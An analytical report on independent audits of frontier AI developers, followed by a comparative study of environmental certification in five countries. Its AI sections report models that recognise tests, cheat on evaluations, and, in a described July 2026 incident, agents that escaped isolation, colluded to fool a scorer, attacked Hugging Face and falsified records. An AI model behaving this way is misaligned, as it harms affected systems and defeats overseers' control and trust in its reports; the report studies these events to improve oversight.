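Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework not to release any model that can give a novice substantial help with making a known pathogen until filters stop at least 95 percent of dangerous requests in a set test. In March, the developer finds that a new model can give such help. It tests the filters, which stop 97 percent, and its release committee approves the model the next day.

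An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who visits in September would ask for the release procedure and the records of a few releases, but the standard doesn't require the auditor to test the model. If the sample includes this release, the auditor would check that both tests took place, that the results came before the approval, and that the people who signed had the authority to sign. If the committee had signed on Monday and the filter results had arrived on Wednesday, the auditor could record a nonconformity even though the filters passed.

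An AAL-1 auditor would spend a few weeks, mostly testing the model itself. They would ask it their own biology questions with the filters off to see whether it crosses the threshold, then try to get dangerous answers with the filters on. They would read the committee's decision but largely take the developer's word that it describes what happened. Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions would not call such a limited check an audit.

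An AAL-2 auditor would have months to rerun some of the developer's tests, confirm that customers received the tested model, read the committee's minutes and ask people in several departments how the decision was made. An engineer might mention that the filters at first stopped only 91 percent, and that the team then removed the hardest prompts from the test. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors primarily need access to people and would get no more done with a million documents than with none.

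| | ISO/IEC 42001 auditor | AAL-1 auditor | AAL-2 auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its process? | Yes or no, for sampled releases within the certificate's scope | Only as far as the documents show | Yes or no, for the releases examined |
| Is the process adequate? | Whether the developer has criteria and reviews its controls | Whether the tests or filters have obvious weaknesses | Whether the tests and filters hold up when the auditor repeats and attacks them |
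| Is the system safe? | No opinion | No danger found by standard methods in a few weeks | Stronger evidence, for the versions and uses examined |

An AAL-2 auditor's confirmation that the developer followed its release procedure doesn't settle whether 95 percent is enough. If attackers send 10,000 dangerous requests and the filters perform as they did in the test, 300 get through. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much each answer helps the attackers, which nobody can yet measure well.

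### Checking a real threshold

The example assumes that the developer can tell when a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests this may be the hardest step. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) that Anthropic would reach this threshold when AI let it make two years of progress in one. Before that happens, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to start monitoring all of its internal development work. When it published a risk report in August, the company thought its models were still short of the threshold.

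METR spent 11 weeks checking this claim, using internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff. The project was separate from the embedded evaluation that began in October. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is in the middle of that range. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks it looks as if Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

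Whether the threshold has been met also depends on its wording. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. If the threshold counts only that part, the best estimate falls to about 1.8 times, just short of the threshold. An auditor would need to know, before anyone saw the results, which reading the developer meant.

Anthropic may also have been right in August, since METR's figure is for October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also warned that the underlying tests could exaggerate the real improvement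 because they cover tasks that are easy to verify.

METR's access produced a more up-to-date answer than Anthropic's public documents, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's own team had some disagreements about the findings.

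### Tests that become too easy

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and METR has been running out of tasks that the strongest models can't do. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

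The figures were already uncertain below that level. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in April that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Long tasks are also expensive to time. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) explained that its results were becoming more sensitive to how analysts handled the data, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

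In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
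|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgment seems reasonable, but if a safety framework had set a threshold of 40 hours, an auditor could have put the model above or below it.

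METR expanded its tests in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one that required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The new tasks make the May notice partly out of date, but people have to judge the answers to open-ended tasks like this one, so scoring is slower and more open to dispute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

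Performance on tests can differ from performance at work, too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, well below what time horizons of 11 hours or more would suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and greatly overstate what AI can do in messier real work. If so, a developer that relies on benchmarks might add safeguards too early. But an auditor should worry more about tests that make a model look less dangerous than it is.

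### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better in the test. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. In August, Transluce researchers gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the person appeared to work for an AI developer. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models don't, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

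Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when nothing indicates that it is being checked. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't help anticipate new problems. Sampling could still show whether test results hold in ordinary use, and auditors with access to a developer's internal logs could do this sampling before public release.

This problem also makes good results hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had caught the misbehaviour and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says the usual pre-release tests can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

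The developer may have a newer model by the time an auditor finishes this work. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and in May its page listed three recent models that it had not yet measured. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model used only internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The internal model was mainly responsible.

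Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together to find a way to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

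METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol only 12 days before the agents started exchanging messages. METR did fairly well at spotting the tendency behind the attack, reporting frequent cheating and attempts to get around restrictions. But the evaluation concentrated on what the model could do, and METR's list of what OpenAI provided does not include the internal model. METR was also reassured by OpenAI's extensive monitoring, which did not prevent the attack. It had warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", partly because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information.

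The later investigation also had narrow terms. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the break-in at OpenAI's own infrastructure or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, though the investigators said that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

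They could describe in detail what the agents did, but finding out why training had produced such agents would require more access. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations of root causes. Investigators would run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

Agents falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but this should worry auditors in particular because they rely on the same records. Brundage and colleagues call for tamper-evident logs only at AAL-4, but this finding gives auditors at every level reason to ask for logs that the agents can't alter, even if they trust the developer completely.

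### What a process audit could have caught

Checking the release commitment would not have prevented the attack, because the internal model had not been released. An auditor could have truthfully reported that every release followed the rules while agents were attacking Hugging Face.

An audit of how OpenAI ran its tests would have had a better chance. The auditor could have asked:

- whether anyone had checked that the tasks were solvable before launching tens of thousands of agents
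- whether anyone had tried to break the isolation under the same conditions as the real test, including the reduced safeguards
- who was watching the agents, and who could have stopped them on Saturday 11 July, when their messages peaked
- what had changed after the earlier incidents during training

All four questions can be answered without measuring how dangerous the model is. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could have asked them if the certificate covered internal research. A missing answer would have given OpenAI something to fix before July, though good answers would not have guaranteed a safe test.

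A process audit would have been less likely to find the flaws in shared software that the agents exploited, because finding them takes specialists who try to break in. It might also have missed the risk of agents working together. If a developer's list of hazards assumes that each agent works alone, an auditor who only checks the controls against that list will find nothing wrong.

### Accidents caused by testing

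The attack began in OpenAI's own tests, but outside testing can cause accidents too. In 2026 several developers ran misconfigured tests, some with the outside evaluator Irregular. A second person can catch this kind of fault by comparing the settings with the plan before the test starts. This check matters more when two organisations share the work, because each may assume that the other has cut off internet access.

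Deeper audits will require more tests of how well a model can hack. These tests give the model a target, often with some of its safeguards switched off, so it could break out of the isolated test environment, a risk that reviewing documents doesn't create. Developers and evaluators could reduce this risk by having someone outside the testing team try to break the isolation first. They should also check the evaluator's own computers, because an audit of the developer alone would miss configuration errors there.

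### How auditing matured in finance and aviation

People who want audits now can reply that no industry waited for complete standards. Accountants, for example, learned what to check partly from an audit that failed. In 1938, the American drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented nearly $20 million of inventory and customer debts. Its auditors had not checked the inventory in person because their profession didn't yet require it. Within a year, American accountants had adopted rules requiring auditors to observe inventory counts and confirm debts with customers.

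The aviation industry also learned from failure. From the late 1950s, regulators made airliners carry flight recorders, which gave crash investigators evidence they had often lacked. Their findings changed how manufacturers designed aircraft and how airlines trained pilots. If regulators had waited to require recorders until they understood every cause of crashes, they would have learned much more slowly.

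This argument strongly supports auditing now whether developers follow their processes, but it gives weaker support to the claim that auditors will soon be able to judge safety. Accountants could count stock the same way for decades, while METR's tests became too easy for the best models within months. Crashes were also common enough to learn from, and each was limited in scale.

Crash investigators also have a legal right to the wreckage and the recorder, whereas METR and Redwood worked on terms that OpenAI had agreed to. AI auditors could learn a lot from incidents like the one in July, but only if outsiders can investigate the causes and publish what they find.

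### Evidence that would settle the question

Two independent teams could audit the same release to test how far AI audits can be trusted. If such pairs of teams usually agreed on whether the developer had followed its process but often disagreed on whether the model was dangerous, a law could reasonably require a formal verdict on compliance and only a reasoned description of the danger.

ErnestScribbler (2026) has already done a small version of this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysing METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could move an individual model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for auditors, who have to judge a particular model rather than the trend.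 Outsiders could not do the same reanalysis for METR's study of Anthropic without the redacted evidence.

Researchers could also score audits against later incidents. Each auditor would first estimate each system's chance of a serious failure in the next six months. Suppose two auditors assess the same 20 systems, and four fail. The first gave every system a 20 percent chance of failure. The second gave a 60 percent chance to five systems, three of which failed, and a 5 percent chance to the other fifteen, one of which failed.

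The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and no failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The first auditor scores 0.16 and the second about 0.11. Both predicted roughly the right number of failures, but the second was much better at telling which systems were risky.

To score auditors fairly, researchers would have to record what the developer changed after the audit, because a developer that acts on a warning may prevent the failure and make a good auditor look like an alarmist. Someone other than the developer would have to look for incidents. Researchers would also have to count failures more common than catastrophes, such as agents getting out of a test.

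The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could provide the data, although the law doesn't require auditors to make forecasts. If the law covers five developers, collecting 20 audits would take four years.

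## How five countries adopted and enforced certified standards

AI audits are too new to have much of a record, but environmental certificates have existed for more than thirty years. Companies in Britain, Germany, the United States, Japan and China have used the same standard, ISO 14001. The five governments differed in what they offered certified companies and in how closely they watched the certifiers.

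### Where the certificates are

In 1997 Japan had 713 certified facilities, the most of any country studied in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (Berliner and Prakash, 2013). In 2007 China had the most, with 55,316.

The table shows the number of certificates in 2016, from IEMA (2017), a British body for environmental professionals, and in 2024, from GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). The last two columns divide these numbers by approximate GDP at market exchange rates. The 2024 figures for Japan and Germany are inferred from the order of GlobalSTD's ranking.

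| | Certificates, 2016 | Certificates, 2024 | Per $100 billion of GDP, 2016 | Per $100 billion of GDP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16,761 | 16,140 | 620 | 440 |
| Germany | 9,444 | about 10,470 | 270 | 220 |
| United States | 5,582 | 5,343 | 30 | 18 |
| Japan | 27,372 | about 22,930 | 550 | 570 |
| China | 137,230 | 381,019 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

Relative to the size of their economies, Britain has about 24 times as many certificates as the United States, and China has more than 100 times as many. Japan's ratio of certificates to economic size rose even though it lost certificates, because the yen fell and its economy shrank in dollar terms.

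Smaller changes in the table mean little. According to Umweltbundesamt (2025), Germany's environment agency, ISO changed its counting method in 2018, so figures from before and after aren't comparable. GlobalSTD also shows the world total more than doubling, from 300,410 in 2023 to 676,232 in 2024, but most of that increase appears only because China's accreditation body was missing from the 2023 survey. The total in 2022 was 529,853.

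Germany's true figure may be higher than the table suggests. GlobalSTD's numbers come from an international database of certificates, and DAkkS, the German accreditation body, states in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that German certifiers don't have to upload anything to it. DAkkS also warns that uploading a client's details without written consent may break the accreditation rules.

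### Britain: a head start and lighter inspection

Britain had an environmental management standard before ISO did. BSI published BS 7750 in 1992, and the drafters of ISO 14001 later used it as one of their models. BS 7750 required much the same system that our electroplating works had to build. Many British companies already held quality certificates, so they knew consultants and certifiers who could help them get an environmental one. When ISO 14001 appeared in 1996, a company certified to BS 7750 could switch with fairly little extra work, and BSI withdrew the older standard soon afterwards.

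UKAS, a non-profit company that the government appoints as the national accreditation body, checks the certifiers. It is independent of the Environment Agency, which inspects factories in England.

The main benefit the state offered certified companies was the prospect of fewer inspections. In the late 1990s, the Environment Agency began scoring industrial sites on how hazardous they were and how well their operators ran them, under a scheme called Operator and Pollution Risk Appraisal. The agency used the scores to decide where to send inspectors and later to help set its charges. A certified management system improved an operator's score, but breaches and accidents worsened it, so a certified site with polluting discharges could still expect inspections.

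This approach assumes a certificate is a sign of lower risk, which Dahlström and colleagues could not clearly confirm for English and Welsh sites. A site's record of breaches is probably the better guide where the agency has one.

A certified British company that breaks its permit faces the same penalties as any other company, though it may keep its certificate.

### Germany: licensed verifiers and legal relief

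In Germany, DAkkS accredits the bodies that certify companies to ISO 14001. A separate organisation, DAU, licenses the environmental verifiers for EMAS, the stricter European scheme, under the Umweltauditgesetz, as Buser (2024) explains in slides for a certification company. DAU can license individuals as well as firms, and it examines them on environmental law and the industries they want to check. An individual verifier who signs a false statement can therefore lose their licence. ISO auditors have no personal licence because their employer holds the accreditation.

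Local chambers of commerce and crafts keep the register, and even after a verifier approves a company, they consult the environmental authorities before adding it. Breaches or unresolved complaints can keep a company off the register, according to *Text from the Indicator Report 2022* (2022), which accompanies the government's sustainability statistics. If an authority later reports a breach, the chamber can suspend or delete the registration.

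In return, the state relaxes some of its checks. Umweltbundesamt's *Indicator* lists advantages for registered companies in energy, water, waste and pollution law. For example, a factory may be able to use its own qualified staff for certain emission measurements instead of hiring an outside laboratory, or submit EMAS documents in place of separate reports. The authority collects less information itself, but it gets a verified public statement and can object to the registration if the company breaks the law.

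Uptake has still been modest. Umweltbundesamt's *EMAS-registrierte Unternehmen und sonstige Organisationen in Deutschland* (2026) gives these figures:

| | 2000 | 2005 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Not counted | 1,491 | 1,113 | 1,115 | 1,122 | 1,228 | 1,284 |
| Sites | 2,669 | 1,958 | 2,184 | 2,455 | 4,533 | 5,510 | 7,686 |

In 2024, the number of registered sites rose by 2,078 while the number of organisations rose by seven. Umweltbundesamt attributes the jump to a large food retailer that registered all its sites. This helped Germany pass its target of 5,000 sites five years early, but a supermarket branch has far less environmental impact to reduce than a chemical plant. The number of organisations is still below its 2005 level, and its recent increase may not be entirely voluntary, because since 2023 German law has required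 companies that use a lot of energy to have either a certified energy management system or EMAS.

Germany nevertheless accounts for a large share of the scheme, with about 29 percent of registered organisations and 38 percent of sites. The European Commission's *EMAS* (2026) counts 4,450 organisations and 20,458 sites in all. Germany has fewer than 30 registered organisations per $100 billion of GDP. British organisations lost their national route into the register when Britain left the European Union. EMAS has been open to organisations outside the Union since 2010, but it has never mattered much in the United States, Japan or China.

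### The United States: a club that the regulator closed

In the United States, private bodies such as ANAB and IAS accredit ISO 14001 certifiers, and the government plays no part. A certifier can choose which body accredits it.

Most of the pressure to certify came from customers. In 1999, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler asked all their suppliers to adopt ISO 14001 (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2011, *An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards*). The request reached only auto suppliers, and few others followed. American facilities held 4 percent of the world's certificates in 2006 and hold less than 1 percent now.

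Delmas and Montes-Sancho also cite a survey sent to 200 American firms that had certified before 1999. Uncertainty about how regulators would use audit information was named as a constraint on adopting the standard by 62 percent, and possible legal penalties for what they disclosed by 60 percent. These firms had certified anyway, so the survey may understate how much such fears deterred other firms. Kollman and Prakash attribute the differences between Britain, Germany and the United States largely to how adversarial each country's regulators are.

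In 2000 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried offering regulatory relief through the National Environmental Performance Track, a program for facilities that did more than the law required. To join, a facility needed an independently assessed environmental management system, a good compliance record and commitments to measurable improvements in its performance. An ISO 14001 certificate helped to show that the system was in place, but it was not required.

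Members got public recognition and a low priority for routine inspections. Some could also report less often or store hazardous waste on site for 180 days instead of 90. These benefits saved money, but members still had to follow nearly all the same rules as other facilities. The EPA could not offer much more without changing the law or persuading the states, which carry out most American inspections.

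The programme had trouble showing that its members deserved special treatment. In 2007 the EPA's Inspector General examined 30 members and found that only two had met all their promises to improve. Members could miss ambitious targets without cheating, and expelling everyone who missed one would encourage members to set easy targets. But some members also had worse records on compliance or toxic emissions than was typical in their industries, which is harder to excuse in a programme for leaders. In December 2008, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran a series attacking the programme for rewarding polluters.

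The EPA closed Performance Track in the spring of 2009, soon after the Obama administration took office. It had about 550 members, a tiny share of the facilities the agency regulates. Coglianese and Jennifer Nash later concluded in *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014) that members differed from similar facilities mainly in being keener to work with government and their communities, and could not be shown to have better environmental performance. The application process seems to have selected for managers who liked that kind of programme. An outside auditor who only confirmed that each facility had a management system would not have corrected this.

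### Japan: exporters and their suppliers

Japanese manufacturers had been slow to get ISO 9000 certificates, and some found that European customers expected them. When environmental standards appeared in Europe, Japan's large exporters did not want to be late again. The trade ministry encouraged them, and by the time ISO published its environmental standard in 1996, many electronics companies were ready to certify.

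The Japan Accreditation Board, a private non-profit body that industry helped to set up in 1993, accredits the certifiers. The state offered little relief from environmental law. It acted more as a promoter and a customer, and some local governments advised small firms. From 2001, a green purchasing law required national public bodies to favour products less harmful to the environment. The law applied to products, but it gave manufacturers that wanted to sell such products good reason to ask what their suppliers were doing.

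Certified companies then spread these practices to their suppliers. Berliner and Prakash cite a study of Japanese facilities by Arimura, Darnall and Katayama (2011). Certification went with a 40 percent higher likelihood that a facility checked its suppliers' environmental record, and a 50 percent higher likelihood that it made them adopt particular environmental practices. A parts maker that had never exported anything could therefore face pressure from export markets through its customers.

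Japan has a mixed record of dealing with cheating by certified companies. After a run of scandals at such companies, the economy ministry issued guidelines in 2008 for restoring trust in certification. In 2017 the metals company Kobe Steel admitted that it had falsified quality data for products sold to hundreds of customers. Certification bodies suspended or withdrew certificates at some of its plants, but only after this admission. The case was about quality, but it involved the same kind of certifier and audit.

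### China: two layers of state control

China has the most certificates and gives the state the largest role. A certification body needs approval from the Certification and Accreditation Administration, a government agency, before it can do business. A national accreditation service, CNAS, then assesses its competence. Since 2018 the Administration has been part of the national market regulator, which can also inspect and fine certifiers.

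In China, a certifier that issues false certificates can lose its approval and must then stop working there. China's regulator has revoked approvals and publishes cases. In the other four countries, a certifier that loses its accreditation can usually keep selling unaccredited ISO 14001 certificates to anyone who will accept them.

Foreign buyers ask exporters for certificates, and multinationals ask their Chinese subsidiaries for them. Many local governments have subsidised the cost, and buyers who invite bids, including public bodies, often give extra points to certified companies. A factory owner may therefore get a certificate mainly for the points, and would then have little reason to change how the factory treats its waste.

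Christmann and Taylor (2006) studied how seriously Chinese companies took ISO 9000 after certification. Companies took it more seriously when their customers cared about the standard, checked on them and seemed likely to punish a failure. All of the companies were certified, so the accredited audit alone had not brought them to the same level.

The Chinese state also has a conflict of interest, because it wants certificates to be reliable but also wants its exporters to have them. If a regulator closed many certifiers at once, thousands of exporters would have to look for new certifiers.

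### What predicts adoption across countries

Five countries are too few to separate the effects of trade, law and history. Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 139 countries, counting the certified facilities in each from 1996 to 2006. They split the data into the years up to 2000, when half the members of the United Nations had at least one certificate, and the years after, to see whether different factors mattered early and late. Their model accounts for the size of each economy, foreign investment and the previous year's certificates.

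| Feature of the country | Link with certificates, 1996–2000 | Link with certificates, 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| High score for government commitment | More | None found |
| Took part in drafting ISO 14001 | More | More |
| Many EMAS registrations | Slightly more | None found |
| Many international campaign groups and other NGOs | More | Slightly more |
| Trades with countries that have many certificates | More | More, but a weaker link |
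| Competes with countries that have many certificates | More | More, and a stronger link |
| Many ISO 9000 certificates | Slightly more | More |
| Neighbours have many certificates | None found | More |
| Many environmental law firms per person | Fewer | None found |

The study suggests that government helped launch the standard, and that competition and imitation then spread it. Britain's experience with BS 7750 and the quality standards fits this, since certifiers who already sold one certificate could easily offer another.

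In the fullest version of the model, countries that had helped draft the standard had roughly twice as many certificates as similar countries that had not, in both periods. But a country whose companies already wanted a standard was more likely to send people to help write it, so the drafting itself may have had little effect on the number of certificates.

The measure of government commitment is also rather broad. It combines the number of environmental treaties a country has ratified with scores for the quality of its civil service and for political rights. China would score low on political rights whatever its environmental policy, and the measure doesn't include how strictly a country enforces pollution law.

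Berliner and Prakash studied 129 countries from 1997 to 2009 to learn when foreign customers make a difference. For each country, they averaged the number of certificates in the countries it exported to, weighted by each one's share of its exports. A country that sends 80 percent of its exports to a place with 10,000 certificates and 20 percent to a place with 1,000 scores 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 1,000, or 8,200. They did the same for the home countries of its foreign investors.

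They expected these scores to matter only where people distrust the local regulator. A buyer may assume that a factory in a well-governed country obeys the law, but a factory in a corrupt country needs another way to show it. They used corruption as a measure of this distrust, and the results mostly matched their expectation. In a fairly corrupt but otherwise average country, moving from a low export score to a high one was associated with about 3.3 more certificates, and a similar change in the investment score with 1.7 more. These numbers are small, but the typical country in the sample had only 18 certificates. In the least corrupt countries, the associations disappeared or turned negative.

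The finding for investors is weaker, because it faded in an analysis that scaled certificates to GDP and tested exports and investment together. Corrupt countries had fewer certificates overall, so the results don't mean that corruption is good for certification.

This explanation fits China better than Japan, which has fairly little corruption and so should have felt little pressure from foreign buyers. Japan may be an exception, or its exporters may have acted on what they feared European buyers would demand. The study can help explain why certificates multiplied in China. But its method removes the effect of anything about a country that stays the same over time, so it can't explain lasting differences between countries, such as why the United States has always had so few certificates.

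### Three layers of enforcement

If a company's certificate is misleading, the certifier can withdraw it, the accreditation body can suspend the certifier, and the state can punish the company or the certifier for making false claims.

The certifier knows the facts best but has the most to lose by acting on them. Berliner and Prakash mention only anecdotal evidence that auditors typically don't fail the firms that hire them. The ISO Survey doesn't help because it counts only valid certificates, so the total falls in the same way whether an auditor withdrew a certificate for fraud or a company stopped paying for it.

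Confidentiality makes it harder to study how often AI developers lose their certificates in Germany. DAkkS interprets the rules to mean that a German certifier should confirm a certificate's validity only to someone with a legitimate interest, and generally can't publish its clients' details without their consent. It considers publication particularly sensitive for some standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. Researchers would therefore need help from the certifiers or the developers.

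**The accreditation body** sees many audits and can punish a certifier that is lenient with all its clients. UKAS names certifiers whose accreditation it has suspended, and DAU must review each German verifier at least every two years. Isolated suspension notices show that suspensions happen, but not how many careless certifiers escape them. Repeat audits like those in Gujarat would be needed to find out how many certifiers deserved suspension.

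Suspending a certifier affects all its clients, including the honest ones. They may have to find another certifier quickly or explain to customers why their certificates are in doubt. Accreditation bodies therefore have a reason to prefer warnings and extra visits, especially if the certifier is large.

**The state** can use its criminal courts, as France did against PIP's founder, or its consumer and competition laws. European law bans traders from displaying a quality mark they have no right to use, and Britain has kept a similar ban. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission acted in 2011 against Tested Green, which had sold environmental certificates to more than 100 customers without testing any of them. China's market regulator can punish both false certificates and the companies that use them.

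These cases mostly involve fake certificates. A company that has a genuine certificate but neglects its management system is much harder to prosecute, because the certificate attests only that the company passed an audit, which is true. Official statistics on misleading advertising or fraud don't usually count claims about management certificates separately, so they give little idea of how often a state acts against such claims.

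Germany's EMAS register links government enforcement to certification more closely than ISO 14001 does. When an environmental authority finds a breach, it can tell the chamber, which can remove the company from the register, and the company then also loses its legal relief. Under ISO 14001, an authority may fine a factory without its certifier hearing about it until the next visit. Notifying the certifier would take only a letter from the authority, and it would make the certifier less dependent on what the client chooses to mention.

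### What gave the certificates weight

Buyers had the most influence on how many companies certified. The best comparison is within Germany, where the same companies could choose either scheme. EMAS brought legal relief, while ISO 14001 was the certificate that foreign customers recognised. Germany has about eight times as many ISO 14001 certificates as EMAS organisations, even though the ISO count may be incomplete. EMAS also demands more, so companies may have valued the relief, but not enough to justify the extra work.

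Performance Track supports the same conclusion. Its benefits attracted about 550 facilities, while several thousand American facilities paid for ISO 14001 certificates that earned them little from the government. Berliner and Prakash cite costs of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility for setting up the system and having it audited. An important customer can easily be worth that much, which is usually more than a facility gains from being spared a few inspections.

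But buyers often wanted only the certificate. They rarely saw the audit report, and few had much reason to ask for it, since any harm would fall on other people. The Chinese companies that Christmann and Taylor studied did more than the minimum when a customer checked on them and might leave. The threat of losing a customer is also a sanction, and in practice it may be more credible than suspension by a certifier that the company pays.

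Relief was useful in a different way, because the state could withdraw it as a penalty short of prosecution and officials had a reason to check whether the certificate meant anything. German officials could check this because the authorities kept their own records of breaches. The EPA had such records too, but it admitted some facilities with poor compliance histories, and critics could then use the agency's own data against the programme.

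## Whether adversarial regulation discourages audits and disclosure

About six in ten of the early American adopters that Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite worried about how regulators might use their audit results. If that fear is common, strict enforcement could lead firms to look less closely for their own faults, or to keep quiet about the ones they find. But if enforcement is so lenient that firms expect no punishment, they have less reason to fix those faults.

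### Two styles of regulation

David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States. British inspectors usually negotiated with each factory over what it could reasonably achieve and rarely prosecuted. American officials applied more detailed rules, and companies and environmental groups regularly sued them. Vogel concluded that the British approach had protected the environment about as well, with much less conflict.

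Robert Kagan (1991), in *Adversarial Legalism and American Government*, called the American pattern "adversarial legalism". People make policy and settle disputes largely through formal legal contests, in which each side's lawyers gather the evidence and make the arguments. Kagan argued that this pattern arose because Americans expected government to protect them from many more harms than before but did not trust it with concentrated power, so they gave citizens and courts many ways to challenge officials. One advantage is that a resident can sue a polluter that officials have ignored, which is much harder where inspectors settle everything in private.

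### Three countries and the German exception

Kollman and Prakash (2001), in *Green by Choice?*, asked whether these styles explain why firms in some countries adopt certified environmental systems and firms in others don't. Their first hypothesis was that firms are less likely to adopt such systems where business and regulators are on bad terms. They compared Britain, Germany and the United States by the number of certified sites relative to GDP, because nobody had comparable counts of all the sites in each country.

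The hypothesis fits Britain, where uptake was fairly high, and the United States, where it was low. It does not fit Germany, where firms adopted both ISO 14001 and EMAS in large numbers even though industry and government had long fought over how strict environmental law should be. It also does not explain why EMAS was more popular in Germany than in Britain, where relations were friendlier.

Kollman and Prakash concluded that the hypothesis was largely correct but omitted two distinctions. One is between adversarial legalism and what they call prescriptive interventionism, which suggests a state that gives firms detailed instructions but relies much less on lawsuits. A German plant manager might resent an official who demanded an expensive filter but have little fear that a neighbour's lawyer would demand the plant's audit reports. If so, firms can distrust their regulator and still be willing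 to hire an auditor.

They also distinguish procedural policies from substantive ones, a distinction much like that between process and performance standards. They compare procedural policies to deliberately vague international agreements, which meet less opposition at home because governments can adapt them. EMAS is the more substantive of the two schemes, which may have suited a country whose own laws also required results.

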